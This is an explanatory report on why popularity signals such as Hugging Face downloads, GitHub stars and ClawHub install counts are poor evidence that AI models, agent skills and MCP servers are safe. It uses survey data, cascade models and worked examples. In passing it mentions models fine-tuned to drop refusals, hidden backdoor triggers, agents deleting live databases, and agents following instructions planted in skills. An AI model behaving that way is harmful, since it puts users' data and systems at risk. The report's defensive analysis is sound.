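# Why popularity is a poor guide to the safety of AI models and tools

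## What popularity counts record and what safety means here

A popularity signal is any public figure for how many people use or approve of something, such as a download count, a number of stars or likes, a place on a trending list, or a leaderboard rank. Many of the sites that distribute AI models and tools for AI agents show such figures next to each item. People who cannot inspect an item often rely on the figure instead, reasoning that so many others would not use it if something were wrong with it. The figure then serves as a safety proxy, an easily seen substitute for a direct check. How reliable the proxy is depends on what makes the figure rise and on what the person choosing means by "safe".

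### Artifacts and registries

An artifact is the thing a user installs or runs. The most familiar kind is a model, which in practice is a set of files. The large files hold the numbers its developer produced by training, and a small configuration file holds the settings a program needs to load them. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further, often by someone other than the original developer. A package is a bundle of code that programmers build into their own software.

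Skills and MCP servers are two newer kinds of artifact that extend AI agents, which are language models that can act on files, websites and accounts. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that gives an agent a new ability. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes a skill for the OpenClaw agent as a bundle of text built around a file named SKILL.md. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that dates from November 2024. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives examples of these tools that range from searching for tickets to sending cryptocurrency.

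People find and download AI models and tools from registries. Hugging Face is the main one for models. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, counted 2,305,649 models there in December 2025, about a third of which had no documentation file. JavaScript packages come from npm, Python packages from PyPI, and skills for OpenClaw from ClawHub. MCP servers are more scattered. They have an official registry, but Stein found most of them on GitHub, the site where programmers publish source code, and some of those are also on npm or PyPI. Nobody can compare two million models by hand, so people rely heavily on the visible numbers to choose among them.

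### Three meanings of "safe"

A person who calls an artifact safe may mean that it contains no malicious code, such as code that steals passwords or takes over the machine. The fake OpenAI repository described under the case reports is unsafe in this sense.

"Safe" can also mean free of exploitable weaknesses, which depends more on the developer's care than on their honesty. A well-meaning developer can write an MCP server that passes text from a web page straight to the computer's command line, which lets an attacker who controls the page run commands on the computer.

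For models, safety also means that the model itself behaves acceptably. For example, it refuses to help with serious crimes and does not deceive its user or take drastic steps that nobody asked for. According to Stein, an agent's underlying model determines its tendency to misbehave, and its tools determine whether that tendency turns into harmful action. An agent limited to reasoning tools can mislead its user, while agents that can run code and change databases have deleted live databases by mistake.

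An artifact can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose someone takes a well-known chat model, trains it further on a few thousand conversations in which the assistant agrees to every request, and uploads the result as a file that holds only numbers. A malware scanner correctly finds nothing, because the file contains no program, and the software that loads the file may have no known flaws. But the model will now write ransomware for anyone who asks, so a company that wanted a well-behaved customer-service assistant doesn't have one.

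Even checks aimed at similar dangers can disagree. According to Rotifer, which makes a code scanner for skills, a skill can earn that scanner's top grade while OpenClaw's scanner marks it as suspicious, because Rotifer's looks for patterns in code and OpenClaw's looks for inconsistent behaviour. Rotifer has an incentive to promote its scanner, but this claim is modest. A download count is even less detailed than a scan result, because it doesn't distinguish between the three meanings of safety.

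### What raises a download count

Hugging Face measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files. A model may consist of dozens of files, so counting requests for all of them would turn one download into dozens. According to *Models Download Stats*, Hugging Face therefore counts only requests for "query files", by default config.json and a few others with similar names. When a program loads a model, it requests config.json, and the server adds one to the count. The server counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which fetch only information about it, such as its size. The count can therefore rise without anyone having received the model.

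Hugging Face does not correct these figures for repeat visits by the same user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. To count distinct users, a publisher must buy the request logs, an add-on to the Enterprise Plus plan that covers only the publisher's own artifacts. For datasets, the company counts everything that one IP address downloads from a dataset within five minutes as one download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*. It has not extended this rule to models.

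The model counter can also undercount. In a forum thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher found that real downloads were not counted until the publisher added a dummy configuration file unrelated to the model. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), reports drops in all-time totals, which should only grow. The total for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days in June 2026. Hugging Face's staff called this a known issue. Errors of this size matter to someone choosing between models with similar counts, but hardly matter to someone comparing a model that has ten million downloads with one that has a hundred.

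npm counts deliveries. Each time its servers successfully send out the compressed file that contains a package, the package gains a download. When npm's *numeric precision matters* set out this rule in July 2014, it listed what the total takes in besides people: automated build servers, mirrors (complete copies of the registry that other organisations keep) and robots that download every package in order to analyse it. Caches pull the other way. A computer that has already installed a package usually keeps a copy and does not ask for it again. npm called the numbers "directional indicators" of popularity and warned that they are not a count of users.

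PyPI stopped showing download counts on its pages in 2013. The announcement, *PyPI Download Counts*, gave as one reason that a single known mirroring script accounted for a quarter of downloads when last checked. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* still defends the decision. It cites caches, mirrors and deliberate inflation, and adds a reason that would apply even if the counts were perfect: "Just because a project has been downloaded a lot doesn't mean it's good". The raw logs remain public, and other sites use them to produce counts. The *FAQs* of one such site, PyPI Stats, say that it excludes known mirrors from its cumulative totals but has no easy way to remove automated builds.

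Download totals can differ widely from the number of people using a package, as Estève, a developer of the widely used machine-learning package scikit-learn, shows in *PyPI in the face*. Scikit-learn has about 100 million PyPI downloads a month, while its website has 1.2 million visitors. Its most downloaded release in 2025 dated from Christmas Day 2021. On the day in May 2025 that he examined, over half the downloads went to machines running Amazon's versions of Linux, which suggests cloud computing. Only 10 to 15% carried the marker of an automated build, so Estève can only guess that automated cloud work explains the rest. Downloads by mirrors and other programs distort small counts most, which makes the totals for new packages especially unreliable. For a new package called skore, the installers that people normally use accounted for 29% of the downloads he listed for March 2025, and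 mirrors and other programs accounted for most of the rest. By June the same installers accounted for about 72%.

### Stars, likes, installs and trending lists

Starring a project on GitHub takes one click. GitHub's *Saving repositories with stars* describes a star as a way to find a project again and to show appreciation to its maintainer. People can star a project without having run or read its code, yet many of GitHub's rankings use stars. Likes on Hugging Face also take one click, and they drive its trending list. In the notes to a dataset of daily trending lists, Hugging Face's Sylvain Lesage writes that the lists reflect the past week's likes and that users might be tempted to generate fake ones. The exact formula does not seem to be public. The model catalogue, which held 2,977,069 entries in a mid-2026 copy, appears in trending order unless the visitor picks another, so recent likes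 affect which models newcomers see first.

ClawHub's install counter is stricter. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, a skill's count rises only when a logged-in user finishes installing it with the command-line program, and each user counts once, no matter how many times they install it. But removing a skill does not lower its count, so a user who deletes a skill after seeing it do something alarming is still included in the total.

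Each signal records a different act, so models that are popular by one signal are often not popular by another. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year report, lists only one model among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns text into numbers for search, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months and 5,156 likes. The preference leaderboards discussed later use another signal, ranking models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

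### How one team becomes thousands of downloads

A hypothetical team of six programmers builds a chatbot around a small model from Hugging Face. Each change to the code triggers an automated test build of five jobs. Each job runs on a fresh machine, so it can't reuse a copy of the model that an earlier job fetched. Each job loads the model and requests config.json once. With 40 changes a day, the team makes 40 × 5 = 200 requests a day. Over 22 working days that comes to 4,400 downloads, all from six people who chose the model once. If their software also sends a HEAD request before each GET, to check whether the file has changed, the count under the published rule would be 8,800.

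That is enough to make an obscure model look established. The AI Wire reports that 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Our six programmers would take a new model past all of those on the first day, without meaning to promote it.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Automated builds of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. To get closer to real adoption, they used Hugging Face's internal records and counted at most one download per user per day. This would cut the invented team's count from 4,400 to 22 if all its jobs ran under one account. They also found that outdated software keeps downloading old models without any meaningful use, so for many comparisons they counted only downloads made within a year of a model's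 creation. The count that ordinary visitors to the site see includes neither correction.

Automated downloads are still genuine, and npm rightly noted in a 2014 post that they are a useful measure of use for testing and build tools, which exist to run inside automated builds. But 4,400 repetitions of one choice are no better evidence of safety than the choice itself. Software now makes some of the choices too. According to Hugging Face, coding agents such as Claude Code have sent its site tens of millions of requests, including searches for models.

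### What downloads of MCP servers leave out

Counts can also miss most of the use an artifact gets. The best evidence is Stein's study of 177,436 tools on 19,388 MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. To estimate which tools people use, Stein looked for download figures on npm and PyPI but found them for only 3,854 servers, about a fifth.

Download counts, where they exist, record installations rather than tool calls. If an agent uses a server ten thousand times after one installation, the count rises by one. The count leaves out servers that run remotely on their provider's computers and connectors that a chatbot company has already copied and checked, such as those in claude.ai, because the user downloads nothing. It also misses installations from private mirrors, cached copies and code taken directly from its source. Stein concludes that downloads may mostly show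 which tools developers are trying out, rather than which are in routine use.

Smithery, another registry of MCP servers, has usage figures that include remote servers, which allows a partial check. Software and other IT tools make up 90% of the npm and PyPI downloads but 80% of the uses on Smithery, so in this comparison the downloads are skewed only slightly towards programmers. They are a reasonable guide to broad trends, which is how Stein uses them, but they are not enough for deciding whether to trust a particular server.

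That person has two things to find out about any count. The first is whether it is real, meaning that it reflects many different people deciding to use the artifact rather than builds, mirrors or a publisher inflating the figure. The second is whether a real count makes the artifact any more likely to be free of malicious code, free of exploitable weaknesses or acceptable in its behaviour.

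## Surveys and platform rules: who treats popularity as a sign of safety

Most developers surveyed say they look at popularity figures before choosing software. It is less clear whether they treat those figures as a sign of safety, because few researchers have asked. The plainest statements that popularity is a sign of trustworthiness come from published advice and from instructions people have written for AI agents.

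### What developers report

The largest survey on the question predates the boom in AI models. In March 2017, for *What's in a GitHub Star?*, Borges and Valente (2018) asked 4,370 developers who had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects whether they considered the number of stars before using or contributing to a project. Of the 777 who answered, 73% said yes and 23% said no. About a fifth of all who answered said that stars influenced them strongly, for reasons related to quality, stability and continued support. One respondent thought stars gave the best quick indication of whether a package was "production ready". Borges and Valente did not mention safety in the question, and people who have just starred a project probably care more about stars than the average developer does.

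Borges and Valente also asked these developers why they had starred the project. Only 36.7% said they used it or had used it, while 51.1% had bookmarked it for later. The question was open-ended, so some users may not have thought to mention that they used it. Even so, a developer who takes 10,000 stars to mean 10,000 satisfied users is probably far off.

The best-known evidence about AI models comes from *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), for which Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 engineers who had each published between 4 and 2,500 models on Hugging Face. Most used popularity to choose between models because it indicates "[community] trust in the model". One said that popularity usually goes along with maintenance and can indicate quality, and another called a model with many downloads a good starting point. When discussing the difficulties of reusing models,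 ten complained of missing details and nine of performance that fell short of the publisher's claims, but only three raised security or privacy risks. The engineers tested the models they shortlisted for how well they did the task, and a model with a hidden backdoor could pass such a test.

A more recent survey covers organisations. Gerosa and Lawson (2025), in *The State of Global Open Source 2025*, a Linux Foundation report with 851 respondents, asked what an organisation usually does before using a new open-source component. Respondents could tick several answers, and the pattern depended heavily on size:

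| Step before using a new component | 1–249 employees | 250–9,999 employees | 10,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at ratings or statistics | 44% | 35% | 27% |
| Use automated security testing tools | 16% | 35% | 47% |
| Check how active the community is | 58% | 37% | 36% |

Small organisations were nearly three times as likely to look at ratings or statistics as to run automated tools, while the largest were more likely to run the tools. This would make sense if small companies relied on popularity in place of checks they can't afford. The survey doesn't prove that, because "ratings or statistics" covers more than download counts and nobody asked respondents what they hoped to learn from them. But Gerosa and Lawson report the answers as security practices.

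AI researchers are warier. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards for language models. Seven knew that companies can tune their models to do well on fixed tests. The interviewees reportedly distrusted the rankings but used them as "weak priors", or rough guides for narrowing the choice. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, so this finding needs some care.

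These researchers relied mostly on other people when choosing models. Seven named peer recommendations as their main way of choosing, and some waited to use a new model until others had started. This was herding, or choosing what others chose, but it didn't require a public popularity count. Seven also tried models themselves. The researchers' main complaint about leaderboards was the lack of prices. Only those in systems and privacy asked for measures of resistance to attack or information about where a model came from.

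### Asking about security directly

Developers give popularity much less weight when they compare it directly with security. To build a trust score for software packages, Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, asked ten developers which factor mattered more in each pairing of nine factors. A standard calculation turned the answers into weights that add up to 1. Security had the highest weight (0.277), followed by code quality (0.164), and reputation had the lowest (0.037). Albrecht and Reitmann measure reputation by GitHub stars and give full marks at 3,800, so stars can contribute at most 3.7% of the total score.

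Albrecht and Reitmann acknowledge that ten developers are too few to settle the matter. They also cite earlier work by Alarcon and colleagues, who found that developers rely heavily on reputation when choosing software to trust. Both results can be true, because almost anyone will say that security matters more than stars, but a project's front page shows its stars and not how secure it is.

Giving developers better security information might not much change which packages they choose. *What's in a Package?* (2024) describes a more direct signal than popularity, a count of the security-sensitive functions that a package calls. Of the 110 developers who responded to a survey, 44.6% said they would consider this count when choosing packages, including 20% who would keep their current package and use the information in future decisions. Only 19.1% would pick the package with the fewest such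 calls. The response rate was 1.4%, and people who answer a survey about security are probably more interested in it than those who don't, so the true figures may be lower.

All of this evidence consists of what people say about their choices. Someone who picked the first search result may later explain the choice by its documentation, and someone who never looked at a vulnerability report may still rank security first. Records of actual choices avoid that problem, but they don't show why people chose as they did. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) checked claims from earlier interviews against the registry's data and found that more popular models have more descendants (models built from them). The researchers took this as support for the claim that popularity drives selection. But the same pattern would appear if nobody looked at download counts, because a good model attracts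 both downloads and fine-tunes, and making a fine-tune usually involves downloading the original. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the count that people see without changing the artifact, as in the experiments described later.

### Popularity in published advice

Written advice is better evidence of how people interpret popularity figures, because its writers have to say what they think the figures mean. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Sayed and Schuldt (2025) set out a method for choosing a language model. They write that higher downloads are a stronger sign that a model is widely used and that the community trusts it. They add that high downloads may also suggest that a model is well documented or reliable. They warn that automated programs can inflate downloads, and they leave community votes to the last of the method's three stages, but they still describe downloads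 and likes as a possible vote of trust.

Their own data show that downloads can be a very poor measure of community trust. OPT-125M is second in their September 2025 list of the most downloaded text-generation models, with 8.1 million downloads and 218 likes. vLLM's automated builds keep downloading it for tests, so its download count largely reflects software testing rather than people's trust in the model.

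Researchers also use downloads to decide which models to study. *PTMPicker* (2025), which presents a tool that helps developers find models, started with 253,561 Hugging Face models that had some documentation. It kept those with at least 2,000 downloads in the past month, in order to include "well-maintained and widely adopted models". That left 5,069, or 2%. Passing the threshold shows a kind of adoption but is weak evidence of maintenance. The six programmers in the earlier example downloaded their obscure model 4,400 times a month, which would have been enough to pass the threshold even if nobody maintained the model.

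Other researchers have warned against the habit, though usually because of performance. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) advises against choosing a model only by its downloads or likes, citing a German sentiment model that ranked 12th by downloads and 266th by accuracy on one set of test data. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) is more relevant to safety. Drawing on earlier studies, it reports that developers take frequent use as a sign of stability and community endorsement, but that known vulnerabilities can greatly reduce their trust even in a popular library. If so, developers presume that a popular package is safe, though learning of a vulnerability can change their minds. This presumption matters most for new packages and skills, because it may be that nobody has examined them yet.

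Official guidance is divided on whether popularity is a sign of safety. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, counts wide use in a project's favour. Its *Concise Guide for Evaluating Open Source Software* (2025) argues that widely used software is more likely to come with information on how to use it securely, and that more people will care about its security. Both reasons are plausible, but they concern exploitable weaknesses and mistakes in use. They give little assurance against a publisher who made an artifact popular in order to steal passwords.

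OpenSSF also recommends checking whether a package with a similar name is more popular, because the less popular one could be an impostor. This is a sounder use of popularity because it only has to help users identify the original of a package they already want, not show that the original is safe. The same guide warns against choosing software because large companies use it or because it is in fashion. Its many other checks include security audits and a trial run in an isolated environment.

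In *How to Select an Open-Source Software* (2025), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI recommends judging a project's history and reputation by its age, the regularity of contributions, the experience of the main contributors and the maturity that users and the trade press attribute to it. ANSSI mentions neither downloads nor stars. Its other points include how quickly the project fixes critical vulnerabilities and whether outsiders have analysed its security.

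Some evaluations of AI agents base a large share of the score on adoption. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) scores 50 agents on test results (35%), adoption (25%), what people write about them online (20%) and the health of the project (20%). Adoption combines GitHub stars, package downloads and installations in a popular code editor. The paper does not present the score as a safety rating, and none of the four parts measures safety. An agent that leaked its users' files would lose points only once people noticed and complained, left the project or stopped installing it.

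Adoption was also a poor guide to ability in Gao and colleagues' data. The correlation between adoption and test results was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Missing data may have lowered that figure, since they gave a neutral score to agents without published test results and an adoption score of zero to products whose use they couldn't observe.

### Install thresholds for AI agents

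Some instructions for AI agents tell them to use popularity as a check on quality. Vercel Labs' *find skills*, published by the software company Vercel, is a skill that helps an agent search for other skills. It describes a leaderboard that ranks skills by total installs as surfacing the most popular and "battle-tested" options. Under a heading about verifying quality, the copy on Claude Marketplaces, a third-party directory, tells the agent to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs, to be cautious with anything under 100, and to be sceptical of a skill whose source project has fewer than 100 stars. The only other check listed is the publisher's reputation, with Vercel, Anthropic and Microsoft as examples of sources to trust.

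The heading refers to quality rather than safety, but none of these three checks involves opening the skill, and the agent may be about to install code that can read its user's files. A dishonest publisher can also learn from the numbers exactly how many installs and stars to aim for.

Many agents may be following this rule. Vercel's search skill tops one directory with about 1.9 million installs, according to ClawHub's *Find Popular Skills*, which repeats the 1,000-install threshold and calls a project with over 100 stars "credible". The figure doesn't show how many installations are active. Agents that follow the rule will tend to install skills that already have more than 1,000 installs and skip new ones. Future counts will then partly reflect the rule itself, so an agent would be wrong to read them as the experience of independent users.

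*Find Awesome Skills*, another entry in the skills.sh directory for the same task, instead tells the agent to treat install counts as "a weak signal, not proof of quality, relevance, or safety". The agent should normally inspect the top three candidates and treat each as untrusted until then. This takes more time and computing, but the agent at least examines a skill before installing it. It may still miss a well-hidden attack or fall for instructions inside the skill it is reading.

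### Reach as a reason for scrutiny

Regulators and security funders often treat popularity as a reason for closer scrutiny rather than a sign of safety. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", including adversarial testing and the reporting of serious incidents. Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model belongs in that group, including the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion. Passing 10,000 business users does not by itself settle the classification, since the Commission also considers other criteria, such as the computing power used in training and the model's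 capabilities. But a large user base counts towards closer supervision, and none of the criteria treat it as evidence of safety.

*The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) notes that people who fund open-source security have also used popularity, measured by install counts and the number of other packages that depend on a project, in security-related decisions about grants. According to Henrik Plate, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, OpenSSF's Alpha-Omega project used a "criticality score" as one starting point for choosing where to work. That score is based partly on the number of dependents, but the count can include only open-source ones, so it misses companies that use a package in private code.

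The two readings of popularity are compatible because a user wants to know which tool is safer, while a regulator wants to know which could harm more people. Suppose one tool has a thousand users and a 2% chance of containing a serious flaw, while another has a million users and a 1% chance. A user choosing on safety alone should pick the second. A regulator who can examine only one should also pick the second, because the expected number of people exposed to a flaw is 10,000, compared with 20 for the first. The regulator should make the same choice even if the popular tool is no safer, but the user has a safety reason to prefer it only if it is less likely to be flawed, which a survey of developers' beliefs cannot show.

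## Theory: when other people's choices carry information

A popular tool is less likely to be flawed if its users learned something about its safety before choosing it and the number of users reflects what they learned. Since the early 1990s, economists have modeled people who choose one after another and can see earlier choices. In these models, after only two choices, the number of people who chose an option can stop reflecting what people know, even when everyone is honest and reasons well.

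### Independent tests and Bayes' rule

Suppose that every programmer who considers a new tool first runs a safety test of their own. The tests are rough. A safe tool passes 70% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. Programmers install the tool if it passes and leave it alone if it fails. An installation is then 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33 times as probable if the tool is safe as if it is unsafe. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule turns it into a change of belief:

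odds of "safe" afterwards = odds of "safe" before × likelihood ratio

If safe and unsafe seemed equally likely at the start, the odds of safe were 1 to 1. One installation raises them to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70%. If the tests are independent, so that one tester's mistake doesn't make the next tester's more likely, each further installation multiplies the odds by 2.33. After ten installations and no refusals, the odds are about 4,800 to 1. A refusal divides the odds by 2.33, so ten installations and four refusals give the same odds as six installations and no refusals, about 161 to 1.

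Popularity is most informative in this case, because many weak tests add up to a strong conclusion. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of this research, describes a corresponding result for long sequences of people. If everyone could see the private information of everyone before them, the group would eventually settle on the right choice, even if each person's information was poor.

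The multiplication only works if each installation involves a new test. The six programmers in the earlier example produced 4,400 downloads from one decision, which justifies multiplying by 2.33 at most once. Ten thousand users who all relied on the same scanner also count as one test, since they all miss whatever the scanner misses. And if the test has nothing to do with safety, an unsafe tool passes it as often as a safe one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay the same no matter how many people install the tool.

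### How a cascade starts

People who can see earlier choices can have a good reason to stop relying on their own tests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows when this happens. In its basic model, people decide in a fixed order whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private hint, which is right with probability *p* > 1/2, and sees all earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Anyone who finds adopting and rejecting equally attractive tosses a coin. Everyone reasons correctly and wants only to make the right choice, so nobody conforms for its own sake.

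Suppose people decide in turn whether to install a tool that is either safe or unsafe, and the first three are Ada, Ben and Cleo. Ada has only her own hint, so she installs the tool if the hint is good and declines if it is bad. Ben can therefore work out Ada's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees with hers, he does what she did, but if it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

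Now suppose that Ada and Ben both installed the tool and Cleo's hint is bad. Her bad hint exactly cancels Ada's good one, which leaves her with Ben's decision to weigh. Ben would have installed the tool after a good hint and, half the time, after a bad one. If the tool is safe, the probability that he installs it after Ada is *p* + (1−*p*)/2 = (1+*p*)/2. If it is unsafe, the probability is (1−*p*) + *p*/2 = (2−*p*)/2. The likelihood ratio of Ben's choice is therefore

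(1+*p*) / (2−*p*)

which is greater than 1 whenever *p* is greater than one half. The evidence still favours the tool, so Cleo installs it against her own hint. At *p* = 0.7 the ratio is 0.85 / 0.65 ≈ 1.31, and she should think the tool safe with a probability of 57%.

Cleo would also have installed it after a good hint, so her choice reveals nothing about which hint she got. The fourth person therefore faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after that. This is an informational cascade, a run of choices in which each person follows earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. Further installations raise the install count without adding evidence. At *p* = 0.7, Ada's and Ben's installations together give odds of 2.33 × 1.31 ≈ 3.05 to 1, or 75%, and after a million more installations an observer should still put the probability at 75%.

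The chance that a crowd ends up wrong follows from taking people in pairs. For an unsafe tool, both members of the first pair install it with probability (1−*p*)(2−*p*)/2, because Ada's hint must mislead her and Ben must either have a misleading hint too or lose the coin toss. They both decline with probability *p*(1+*p*)/2. With the remaining probability, *p*(1−*p*), they split. A split tells Cleo nothing, so she starts afresh and the next pair repeats the process. The chance of a wrong cascade is therefore the share of wrong pairs among those that don't split:

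(1−*p*)(2−*p*) / (2(1−*p*+*p*²))

At *p* = 0.7, a pair is wrong 19.5% of the time, right 59.5% of the time and split 21% of the time, so the chance of a wrong cascade is 19.5 / 79, or about 25%. A safe tool has the same chance of ending up in a cascade of refusals.

| Accuracy of each person's hint | Chance that one person acting alone is wrong | Chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice |
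|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |

Following the crowd is thus slightly better than relying on one's own hint, which is why sensible people do it, but it is far worse than pooling the hints. If 100 people with 70% hints tested a tool separately and then took a majority vote, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that people who see only one another's choices always miss more than half of the improvement that pooling would bring. The outcome also depends heavily on the order in which the hints happen to arrive. If the first four are good, good, bad and bad, everyone installs the tool, but if the same four arrive as bad, bad, good and good, nobody does.

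Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar conclusion and illustrated it with an extreme example. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people have private hints in favour of B, but the one whose hint favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's hint cancels the first person's, so the second person also goes to A because of its slight initial advantage. All hundred end up at A, although their combined information makes it practically certain that B is better. People who join the herd do the best they can for themselves but deprive everyone behind them of what they know, a harm Banerjee calls a "herd externality". In his formal model, a large enough group does better if the first few people cannot see one another's choices.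 A registry could apply the same idea by hiding the counts of new artifacts for a while.

These models assume that testing takes no effort, but reading the code of an MCP server can take hours. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their survey that even a little effort changes the outcome when everyone's test is equally accurate. The first person runs a test if the expected benefit justifies the effort. The second can copy that choice without testing. A second test could at most contradict the first and produce a tie, so running it never helps, and nobody after the first person tests anything. If each test is right 70% of the time, the crowd is wrong 30% of the time, no matter how large it grows.

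The same thing happens when tests are free but the first person is known to be slightly better informed than the rest. Everyone copies that person immediately, so the whole group's choices reflect only what that person knew. Early adoption of a new agent tool by a respected engineer or company could have this effect. Thousands of later installations would then reflect one opinion, which may have been about convenience rather than safety.

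### Faked adoptions in the model

A dishonest publisher can start a cascade with two accounts. If the publisher of an unsafe tool installs it twice before anyone else arrives, and Cleo takes both installations at face value, she reasons as before and installs the tool regardless of her own hint. So does everyone after her. When hints are right 70% of the time, the two fake installations raise the chance of a wrong cascade from 25% to 100%.

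Users want to see more than two installations before they trust a tool, and the threshold in the Vercel skill described earlier is 1,000. But a publisher only has to fake enough installations to reach the point where people stop using their own judgement. Real users then add the rest, so most of an unsafe tool's installations can be genuine even though the publisher started the run. An audit that later removed the fakes would still leave a large total.

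People who suspect that a popularity count is inflated can give it less weight. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) adds fake adopters to the cascade model. Everyone knows how common the fakes are, but not which adoptions are fake. A careful observer therefore gives each adoption less weight but each refusal full weight, since fakes never refuse. If half of all arrivals are fake and hints are 70% accurate, the likelihood ratio of an adoption falls from 2.33 to 1.31. With no earlier choices to go on, starting a cascade then takes four adoptions in a row instead of two.

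A little faking can even make a bad product less likely to catch on. Poojary and Berry assume that people who are torn between two options follow their own hint instead of tossing a coin, so the percentages here differ from those above. With 70% hints and no fakes, a bad product ends up in a buying cascade 15.5% of the time. With a very small share of fakes, the figure drops to 13.8%, because an adoption that might be fake no longer fully offsets a refusal. One adoption followed by two refusals is then enough to turn everyone away.

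This protection fails when fakes are very common. As their share approaches 100%, the chance that a bad product wins a buying cascade approaches 34% for the same hints, more than twice the chance without any faking. In the model, readers also know exactly how common fakes are, and fakes support good and bad products equally. Someone looking at a real registry doesn't know the share of fakes, either overall or for a given tool, and the publisher of a malicious tool has a particular reason to buy fakes.

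### Why using a tool reveals little about its safety

So far the private hints have been about safety, but in practice people mostly learn whether a tool works. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, whose qualities shoppers can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, whose qualities they learn by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it.

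Car repair is the standard example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) explain in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that the customer can tell whether the car runs again but not whether it needed the repair the garage chose. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. It may be harder to sell unnecessary treatment to patients who can judge it for themselves, though doctors' families may also differ from other people in their health. The paper mainly discusses sellers who know better than the customer what the customer needs. The publisher of a malicious tool deceives users more directly, by hiding what the product does, but users have the same difficulty detecting it.

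Users of a skill that turns scanned invoices into spreadsheets can see whether the figures are right, but they can't tell from the spreadsheets whether the skill also sends every invoice to a stranger's server. An attacker can keep the spreadsheets the same by copying a good skill and adding a few lines to it. The malicious copy is then as likely to satisfy users as the original, so their satisfaction has a likelihood ratio of 1 for malice, however informative it is about quality. Users are similarly unlikely to notice exploitable weaknesses, since a carelessly built server works normally until somebody attacks it.

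Users see only some of a model's behaviour. They soon notice if a chatbot insults customers, so wide and continued use is some evidence that it doesn't. But they won't notice a backdoor triggered only by a phrase they never type, or that the model would help with crimes they never ask about.

A few users do look for hidden problems, so popularity can be some evidence of safety. Suppose one user in a thousand would notice that a tool leaks data and would warn everyone. If the tool leaks, the chance that a given user raises no alarm is 0.999. Silence from 1,000 independent users then multiplies the odds that the tool is safe by about 2.7, and silence from 10,000 multiplies them by about 22,000. A large user base can therefore be strong evidence even about hidden dangers, if it includes enough independent inspectors and they have a reliable way to publish warnings.

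But this calculation depends on its assumptions. If the attacker hides the leak where ordinary users cannot notice it, the silence of 10,000 users is no evidence that the tool is safe. If the publisher added the leak in yesterday's update, years of silence are evidence only about the earlier version. The argument also assumes that users inspect the tool, and they may skip that step because the tool is already popular.

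### A worked example of bought popularity

An attacker who knows that people trust popular tools can try to make a malicious one popular. Suppose a registry has 100,000 tools, 1% of them malicious, and shows a list of the most popular ones. Suppose also that 2% of the legitimate tools reach the list and that attackers pay to get 50% of the malicious ones onto it.

| | Honest tools | Malicious tools | Share malicious |
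|---|---|---|---|
| On the popular list | 1,980 | 500 | 20.2% |
| Not on the list | 97,020 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Whole registry | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

A tool on the list has about a 20% chance of being malicious, twenty times the rate in the registry as a whole. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of safety start at 99 to 1, and a place on the list has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 / 0.50 = 0.04, so the odds fall to 3.96 to 1. Because the ratio is below 1, a place on the popular list is evidence against safety, and a user of this registry would be safer picking a tool at random.

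The result depends mostly on the 50% figure, which is a deliberately severe assumption. If only 5% of malicious publishers bought a place, 2.5% of the listed tools would be malicious. The share would be the same if half of them bought places and moderators removed nine out of ten before anyone saw the list. That is still higher than the registry's average of 1%.

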